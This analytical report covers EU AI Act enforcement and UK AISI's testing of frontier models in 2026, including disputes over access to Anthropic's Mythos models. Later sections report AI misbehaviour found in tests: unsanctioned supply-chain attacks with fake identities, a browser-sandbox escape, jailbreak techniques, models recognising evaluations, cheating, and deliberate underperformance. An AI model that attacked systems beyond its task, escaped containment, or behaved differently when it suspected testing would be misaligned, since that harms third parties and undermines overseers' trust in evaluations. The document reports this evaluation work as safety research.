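The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with a turnover of up to €500 million, and 3% of turnover for a larger one. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the €15 million maximum is 15% of turnover, and this share is higher still for smaller companies.

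These are upper limits, and the actual fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. Before deciding, the Commission must give the developer its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A large fine could therefore take a long time to become final.

### What a company gains by signing

Signing the Code mainly makes a company's dealings with the AI Office more predictable. The European Commission focuses its checks of signatories on the Code, promises them "increased trust", and may reduce a fine if the company has carried out relevant commitments. The AI Office also chairs a joint taskforce of signatories that works on applying the Code consistently.

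These advantages do not include a legal presumption that a company following the Code complies with its duties. A company that follows a harmonised standard, once one exists, will have that presumption for the duties the standard covers.

A company that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess, according to the wording of Article 55 at artificialintelligenceact.eu. It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, which it can do by comparing them with the Code. It can also expect extra requests, typically for more detail, including about changes to a model after release.

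A non-signatory also has more freedom, because the Code's fixed deadlines for incident reports and its clause on outside evaluation do not bind it. It still has to test its models to a high standard and report serious incidents promptly, and the AI Office could decide that its alternative way of complying falls short. The Act also allows the Commission to give a code of practice general validity across the EU through further legislation, so the Code could one day apply to companies that never signed it.

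### The AI Office's staff and its preference for dialogue

The AI Office has few people for this work. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the office had 145 staff across six teams, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The office also has duties beyond GPAI models, so these two teams may not work on them full time. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

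*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks with developers as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. These talks began in the year before the AI Office could impose fines, and the Commission expected them to continue and perhaps intensify afterwards. The formal powers are for cases where the talks are not enough, and even then the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information, tests a model or asks for corrective measures.

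With so few staff, this is a sensible way to start. Engineers may explain a problem more openly in a meeting than in a formal reply that their lawyers have checked, and a company can fix a fault without waiting for a legal decision. But because the talks are private, outsiders cannot see whether officials asked for a change or the company made one.

In a July 2026 letter, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

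The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, suggests that fines would take longer than that. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of the law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, and later against TikTok, Meta and others, but that none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that the investigations still made platforms take the rules more seriously. But the team running them was larger than the AI Office's and had experience enforcing competition law. Formal requests and investigations are therefore a better early sign of how the AI Office is using its powers than the number of fines.

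## Which companies and models each reached

The AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU. AISI sees a model before release only if the developer agrees, and after release it can use whatever the public can use. The Act therefore legally covers many more developers than AISI's voluntary testing. But AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos, one of the most capable models of 2026, five months before any EU body is known to have done so.

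### The companies

The table is current as of early December 2026. "Unclear" means the public evidence is missing or too limited to rely on.

| Developer | AISI access before release | AISI tests after release | Signed the Code | Covered by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, but not for Mythos 5.1 | Yes, including Mythos 5 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes, including GPT-6 Astra | Yes, including ChatGPT Agent | Yes | Yes |
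| Google | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Unclear | Unclear | Safety and security chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Unclear | Possible without consent for open-weight models | No | Yes |
| Main Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI | None known | Possible without consent for open-weight models | None known | Yes, for models they supply in the EU |

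The evidence that AISI had early access to models is strongest for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies have written about this access, and Narayan, the AI minister, named the same three in Parliament. The evidence for Microsoft is weaker, because its agreement with AISI does not establish that AISI has tested a Microsoft model before release.

In May 2026 the US government announced testing deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that the government's older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing under updated terms. A company can let American officials review a model without showing it to the UK's AISI, so xAI's American deal is not evidence of British access.

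AISI may have done most of its early testing after release. It had tested only three of at least 16 models before their public launch, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The Oxford brief gives the same total, so the breakdown probably dates from early 2025. Developers have probably provided early access more often since then, given what Narayan told Parliament.

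The Decoder named Anthropic, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the Code. The Commission's list also includes the French developer Mistral and some smaller firms. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

The three companies known to give AISI early access have all signed the Code. Meta and the main Chinese developers have not signed, and there is no firm evidence that any of them gives AISI early access. Without these companies' cooperation, only the Act and AISI's tests of publicly available products can cover them.

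The extra duties for systemic risk depend on the individual model, so a "yes" in the last column does not mean that every model from that company carries them. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, noted in May that the Commission had not yet used its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk. But a model can be presumed to pose systemic risk because of its training compute, even without a designation.

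### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, publishes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. AISI can download and test such a model without asking permission. It can also retrain its copy to stop refusing harmful requests, which produces something close to the helpful-only models that OpenAI supplied. AISI doesn't need an account with the developer to do this, so the developer can't stop the testing by banning one.

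techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), a summary from a British trade association, states that AISI's evaluations since November 2023 have included open-source models "where relevant".

The drawback is that AISI gets the weights on the same day as everyone else, so a criminal may have a copy before the testers have finished. Even if the developer accepts everything AISI finds, it can't recall the copies already downloaded. Testing a download also leaves out any filters that the developer uses on its own website, so the results apply to the model more than to the developer's product.

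The AI Act also covers open-weight models, but its duties would be hard to enforce against a developer with no staff or sales in the EU. The Commission could fine the company and order it to withdraw the model, but might have trouble collecting the money, and copies already downloaded would keep working.

### Mythos in the spring of 2026

A company can share one model and withhold the next. The most visible case in 2026 involved Anthropic's Mythos models, which the company restricted because of their hacking capabilities.

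| Model and launch date | AISI | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April, selected partners only | Tested it before the announcement | Sought access for months, not known to have received this version |
| Claude Mythos 5, 9 June, selected partners only | Was testing it in July | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September, selected partners only | Did not receive it before launch | ENISA did not have it when it began testing Mythos 5 |
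| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Tested it before release | ENISA had it within about a week |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | White House asked developers to withhold them until a US review | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November, approved users only | Tested it before release | Unclear |

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview generally because of the size of the advance, according to the model's system card, a technical report on its abilities and risks. It gave the model to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Mythos to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do. The inner group consisted of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and another 40 organisations received access.

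AISI already had the model when Anthropic announced it, and Narayan said that the institute had acted on its findings. Elsewhere in Europe, Politico spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it had opened talks with Anthropic. Even the BSI had not been able to test the model.

The AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic because the company had signed the Code, but signing had not committed Anthropic to handing over the model itself. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament on 6 May that their discussions had not led to access.

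Laura Caroli, a researcher who worked on the drafting of the AI Act, explained the EU's position on legal grounds. She said the Act's binding obligations did not apply to Mythos because Anthropic had not released it on the market. That may be right, but the Act's test is whether a company supplies a model for use in the EU, which it can do without selling to the general public. Under the Commission's guidelines, even a model that a company only uses internally can count if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU or affects people's rights there. In April the Commission was still examining how EU law applied to Mythos, and it could not have enforced any conclusion before August.

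Anthropic may also have had more confidence in AISI. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that the AI Office was "an unknown quantity", while AISI had a proven record. He suggested that Anthropic wanted the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy. The Decoder similarly blamed the EU's lack of a body that could work at AISI's technical level.

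Schaefer reported that the US government opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds, which could also explain why Anthropic did not extend access to the EU in May. It is a weaker explanation for the difference in early April, because AISI is also a foreign body and had received the model before the announcement. AISI's existing relationship with Anthropic probably mattered more then.

Thirty members of the European Parliament, from six political groups, called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to Mythos. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by 11 May. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that once the AI Office's powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to the model if needed.

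In the same week, OpenAI offered the Commission ChatGPT 5.5-Cyber, one of its own models for finding security flaws. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission that the purpose was to help defend European institutions and infrastructure. Schaefer reported that the company was sharing the model with the AI Office, businesses and governments. The offer was clearly attractive commercially while Anthropic was under criticism. But it also showed that an EU body could get a restricted model without enforcement powers, if the developer was willing and Washington did not stop it.

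### The offer to ENISA and the American export order

Anthropic changed its position at the end of May. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), it told the Commission that it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing. ENISA would have been the first EU agency with access.

On 9 June Anthropic launched a stronger model in two forms, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 has extra safeguards and was released for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went at first to Glasswing partners, in collaboration with the US government.

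Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to both, citing national security and a reported jailbreak. Britain asked for an exemption but got no special treatment, despite AISI's long relationship with Anthropic. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption.

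Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the EU lost its access within days of the offer. But on 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). This suggests that ENISA never had access to the model and probably lost only the offer of it.

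The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July but continued to influence who could use the most restricted models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported on 18 July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In June it had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked a company to restrict a launch in advance. The US government may therefore have caused some of ENISA's wait over the summer, though how much is unclear from the public accounts.

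AISI got access to Mythos 5 sooner. It was testing the model in July, according to its account of an incident during those tests (AISI, 2026). It is unclear whether the June order also interrupted AISI's access.

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* contrasts ENISA's access to Astra, within about a week of its release on 3 September, with the longer wait for Mythos. Access to Mythos came five months after Anthropic's first announcement and more than three months after the offer of access.

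The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. OpenAI released Astra publicly, whereas Anthropic limited Mythos to approved partners, and only Anthropic's model had been under an American export order. The five months are also counted from the launch of Mythos Preview, an earlier model than the one ENISA received. ENISA received Mythos 5 three months after that model's own launch. Even so, AISI tested Astra before its release, while ENISA received it afterwards.

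### Agreement or legal power

The Next Web called ENISA's access voluntary, but also presented it as an early example of Article 55 of the AI Act being applied. Article 55 sets out the developer's duties and gives no regulator a right of access to a model, although The Next Web said it lets regulators examine systemic-risk models.

Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. ENISA's staff could perhaps take part in an evaluation as outside experts, but ENISA cannot demand one itself.

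There is no public sign that the Commission made such a demand for Mythos 5 or Astra. Anthropic made its offer through its own partner programme, about two months before the Commission could use Article 92. ENISA's access therefore almost certainly came by agreement.

The law may still have made agreement more likely. Anthropic completed the arrangement less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its powers, and the Commission had warned in May that it might use them. The AI Office had begun sending formal requests for information in late August. But Anthropic had agreed in principle before any of this, and the American order accounts for part of the delay. The Commission has not said whether its pressure made a difference.

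What ENISA can learn depends on how many safeguards its version has, which neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed. It is also unclear how much of what ENISA finds will reach the AI Office, the body that could act on it under the AI Act.

### The interruption of UK access

British officials were dealing with the loss of their access in the same week that ENISA's access became public. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the company had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before the launch, although comparable American organisations had received it.

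The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats the FT's claim that Anthropic was the first developer to withhold a major model from AISI before launch. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, claimed only that this was a first for Anthropic. The narrower claim is safer because there is no firm evidence that AISI had received every major model from companies such as Meta and xAI.

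AISI still had some access to the new model through Fable 5.1, which was available to ordinary customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. But Fable's safeguards block some of the biology and cybersecurity work that AISI would most want to test. Outsiders did examine the model before release, including METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. As eWEEK pointed out, AISI lost the chance to find problems in time for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch.

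Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision. In the launch announcement, the company said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. British officials suspected that American developers were becoming protectionist. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described a fear in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The Cabinet Office avoided criticising Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

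Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026) noted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that a British official confirmed the report the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. A Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), connects the request with wider White House concern about the cybersecurity risks of new models.

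The official also said that this had been American policy with every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too, or perhaps the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

Before Politico published its story, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House request covered these models and that Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. AISI may therefore have missed Sol and Luna as well, but this is less certain than for Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to be complying with the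 request, while OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

The American government then reversed its position. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that developers could again give AISI early access. Narayan confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release.

The interruption is commonly said to have lasted 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models. The company launched Mythos 5.1 without AISI's tests 40 days before the Telegraph reported the reversal. The date of the original White House request is not public.

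Narayan had lobbied for the reversal, according to the Telegraph, and he gave some of the credit to a recent summit that brought together King Charles, ministers and technology executives. He said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). But he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain regained its access through diplomacy, without gaining any new right to it.

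### Access after the reversal

Claude Mythos 5.2 is the best evidence that early access resumed. Anthropic released it on 9 November, together with a more heavily protected version for general use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card includes a section on AISI's testing, according to Mowshowitz's detailed review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI has since published results from testing a pre-release version of the model.

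This makes the September interruption look temporary, at least for Anthropic. It also answers part of the question The Next Web raised after Mythos 5.1, whether the company had made a single decision or adopted a policy. Anthropic's next launch, Opus 5.5, suggested it was a policy, but the launch after the reversal suggested that the policy had come more from Washington than from Anthropic.

One model is still a small sample. It is unclear whether AISI received every other major model that American developers released after 12 October, how long it had with Mythos 5.2 before the launch, or whether it eventually got the less protected versions of the models it had missed in September. Early access to Mythos 5.2 would not fully make up for missing those models, because people were already using them.

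### Who decided

In April, Anthropic chose to give AISI access to Mythos Preview but did not give EU bodies access. In June it wanted to include ENISA, but a US legal order prevented this. On the public evidence, the September request was only a request, so Anthropic could in principle have refused. But the government making it had cut off the company's foreign customers in June and was influencing its choice of partners in July, so Anthropic was not entirely free to refuse.

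EU law affected access mainly through its limits, because the Commission had no power to demand a model until August 2026 and Anthropic could keep negotiating until then. The Commission has had that power since, but there is no public case of it using Article 92 to obtain a model. ENISA's experience doesn't show whether the power works.

The US government may intervene again. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued after the Mythos 5.1 decision that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too pessimistic after the October reversal, which restored Britain's access within weeks, but the reversal depended on the same government that had made the request.

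A legal right of access would not necessarily solve this problem for the EU. If the Commission demanded a model under Article 92 while an American order forbade the developer to share it abroad, the developer would have to either risk a fine by refusing or break American law by complying. The June order came before the Commission's powers took effect, and no developer is known to have faced that choice since.

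## What UK testing has found and changed

When AISI has had access to a model, it has published measurements of the model's abilities, reported flaws privately to the developer, and released software and methods for other testers. The measurements are detailed and easy to find. The private reports are more likely than the measurements to have made products safer, but outsiders know much less about them.

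### From single challenges to whole networks

Britain and the United States jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. In those tests, US AISI (2024), the body that became CAISI, tested o1's hacking ability on Cybench, a public set of security challenges, and reviewed transcripts of the model's attempts. The UK's AISI uses similar challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag".

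Those two models look weak by current standards. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, so neither Sonnet nor o1 could. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Between those tests, in December 2025, AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an overview of two years of work that covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience averaged 48% on AISI's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. AISI found that the best models had far surpassed these experts in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. Answering questions is a poor measure of laboratory skill, so AISI also tested whether models could write experimental procedures and work out why an experiment had failed.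 It reported considerable progress on both.

Hacking challenges have a similar weakness, since each one tests a single skill and a real attack needs many in sequence. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. The 32-step attack described earlier takes place on a range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps across its ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

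| Range | What the model has to attack | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts; a newer version of it: 6 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control systems, reached through ordinary IT systems | Mythos Preview: none; the newer version: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A better-secured company network with no deliberately planted way in | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

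The results for GPT-5.5 and the newer version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt could easily finish 3 times out of 10 in one test and 6 times in the next. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because no model had completed that range before. The result also supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning about testing one version and releasing another, since Anthropic had made the model noticeably more capable without announcing a new model.

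All three ranges are easier targets than a well-run company. In the two older ones, the model starts with access to the network, no defenders respond, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable systems by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Zero Energy

To answer part of that question, AISI built its hardest range in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a company network that had gone through a security design review and had no intentional route for an attacker, so a model had to find a weakness that the testers had not put there. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra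 models did this without human help in every run they completed. An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Chance cannot explain the gap between 12 successes out of 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol's complete failure. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run of the attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

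But Thesis9 also points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were also off, so the result is a poor guide to the public version, but it is strong evidence that the model itself can break into a fairly secure network. AISI published the result on 1 December, when both Astra models were already on sale, so it could not help the public prepare for their release.

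The test result did get a quick response from another part of government. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. AISI tracks how fast hacking ability is growing so that governments can prepare, and the NCSC turns that knowledge into advice for businesses. A test's link to a change in official advice is much easier to document than its link to a change in a product.

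### How fast hacking ability is growing

To measure the pace, AISI estimates how long a task a model can handle. It asks how much time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time, and calls the answer the model's time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon was 16 minutes. AISI then works out how many months it takes for the best models' horizon to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, the horizon grows over a year by a factor of

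2^(12/*d*)

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

Models' abilities are clearly growing, but the exact rate is uncertain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they cannot show how much further its ability goes. AISI has also timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks, and relies on experts' guesses about how long a person would need for the rest. Still, METR's separate results for software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's figure.

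AISI has also run the same kind of tests on open-weight models. In July 2026 it found that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Later in July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it also trailed the leading American models. If the gap stays this small, a developer that keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards may give defenders less than a year before an open-weight model has the same ability.

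### What GPT-6 Astra did without instructions

Some of AISI's tests measure how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, AISI gave it a hacking exercise to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. AISI was concerned about supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Language models simulated the whole setting, so no real system was at risk. The testers also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers to see what the model would attempt if they didn't block it.

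AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and created fake identities as part of them. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives the headline rate. AISI designed the scenarios to provoke the behaviour, and the classifiers were off. The rate is useful for comparing models, but it would be a mistake to expect anything like 29% in ordinary use.

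### Flaws reported to developers

The clearest public count is OpenAI's figure of more than a dozen vulnerability reports in 2025. It doesn't show how many flaws were fixed, because a report can describe several flaws, or one that the developer decides not to fix. The AI Security Institute's post about the same work gives no figures for flaws or fixes.

The companies differ in how clearly they attribute repairs to AISI's testing. OpenAI credits AISI's reports as a group for the changes it made, without matching each change to a report. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that got past its usual detection, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response to address the whole class of weakness. This is probably the most substantial repair either company has described. But Anthropic was working with both AISI and CAISI and credits them together,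 so AISI's share of the discovery is unclear.

The US body CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day, its fastest documented repair. This example is evidence of CAISI's influence rather than AISI's, though people sometimes cite the two companies' accounts as evidence of AISI's influence in general.

Some independent evidence suggests that safeguards have improved. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, but that finding them was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to break the biological safeguards rose about fortyfold, from ten minutes to more than seven hours, though a determined attacker may well have that much time. AISI had worked with some developers on their defences and can fairly claim part of the credit for the trend.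 But comparing two models cannot show how much of the improvement came from AISI's advice and how much from the developers' own work.

None of these accounts describes a developer postponing a launch because of AISI. AISI's findings did change what OpenAI released in 2025, because the company strengthened its safeguards between rounds of testing. Developers can most easily accept fixes that don't delay a launch, so such fixes are weak evidence of what would happen if AISI found a problem that took months to fix.

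The two most cautious decisions of 2026 also have explanations other than UK testing. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of an advance it could have learned about from AISI's tests or in other ways. OpenAI says it concluded from its own investigation that GPT-6 Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, a level at which its rules require extra safeguards. During that investigation, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer running the browser.

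OpenAI clearly knew about AISI's work on Astra before the launch. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, the day of the model's release, has a section on AISI's tests of the model's behaviour and another on how easily people can monitor it. AISI published its results on supply-chain attacks 25 days later. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything because of those results.

### Software and methods for other testers

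AISI may have its widest influence through its software, because companies can use it without an agreement with the institute. In April 2024 AISI released Inspect, a free program that handles the routine parts of testing a language model, such as giving the model instructions, letting it use tools, holding a conversation over several turns, and having another model grade the answers. In November 2024 AISI added dozens of ready-made tests. Later releases let testers run AI agents in isolated environments and search the records of what the agents did.

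These records matter because a pass rate can be misleading. A model that fails because its tools are broken gets the same score as one that lacks the ability, but only the second failure is evidence of how dangerous the model is. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests, looking for faults in the tests as well as in the models. It found that some models had refused the task and some had trouble with their tools.

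AISI also publishes methods of attack and defence. In February 2026 it described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In October it reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked, but that further training could undo the protection. Such findings can help developers that AISI has never tested, though the attack technique could presumably also help criminals if AISI published too much detail.

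There is little evidence that these tools have changed developers' conduct. The release of a tool doesn't show who used it. One of the few signs of uptake is in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which says that leading developers now report results at several levels of computing power. But AISI had been promoting this practice for only a few months by then, and developers may have come up with it independently.

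### Scores depend on the computing budget

An AI agent works by producing tokens, small pieces of text that make up its reasoning and its commands. Testers normally limit how many it can produce, because tokens cost money. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was making progress.

Until recently the token limit made little difference. AISI and the security company Irregular found that many older models got stuck early and gained nothing from a larger budget. Newer models can work productively for much longer. On AISI's hacking challenges, about 8% of the tasks were solvable only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. If AISI had stopped at 10 million tokens in April 2026, it would have reported that Mythos Preview could not complete the attack.

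Longer tasks suffer most from a low limit. AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*a*, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task takes a model millions of tokens, and a week-long one takes billions. A fixed token budget therefore stops a model before it can finish the most demanding attacks, which are the ones governments worry about most.

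The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI had measured time horizons with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, partly to keep old and new models comparable. The best models' horizon was about two hours at that limit, but about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. AISI's published doubling times are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating what a well-funded attacker could do.

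In a pre-release test, a success is therefore stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a network, it has the ability, whatever the budget was. If it fails, AISI needs to check whether the score was still rising when the tokens ran out, because customers may later spend more than the testers did, and falling prices will make that easier. The problem varies by subject. On a set of health questions, all the models stopped improving within the usual budget, probably because a model cannot check a medical answer the way it can check whether a program runs.

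Larger budgets also take more money and time, and testers have too little of both. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that several testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release, while the cost of computing was soaring. AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives a trustworthy result, and whether results from small budgets can predict those from larger ones. Until it succeeds, a short test just before launch could miss abilities that customers find within weeks.

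### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure doesn't show how often the model concluded it was being tested, or whether that conclusion changed its behaviour.

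Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. Its researchers looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated how much the model's behaviour changed, or even in which direction. The complaint is fair, because the figure is hard to use without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse when it suspected a test.

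Hiding a test from a capable model is difficult. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated environment and tried to remove the clues. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

In tests of ability, a model could deliberately do badly to look harmless. AISI has compared ten methods for detecting this. It has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Neither problem casts much doubt on a result like Zero Energy if testers can follow a genuine break-in step by step in the transcripts.

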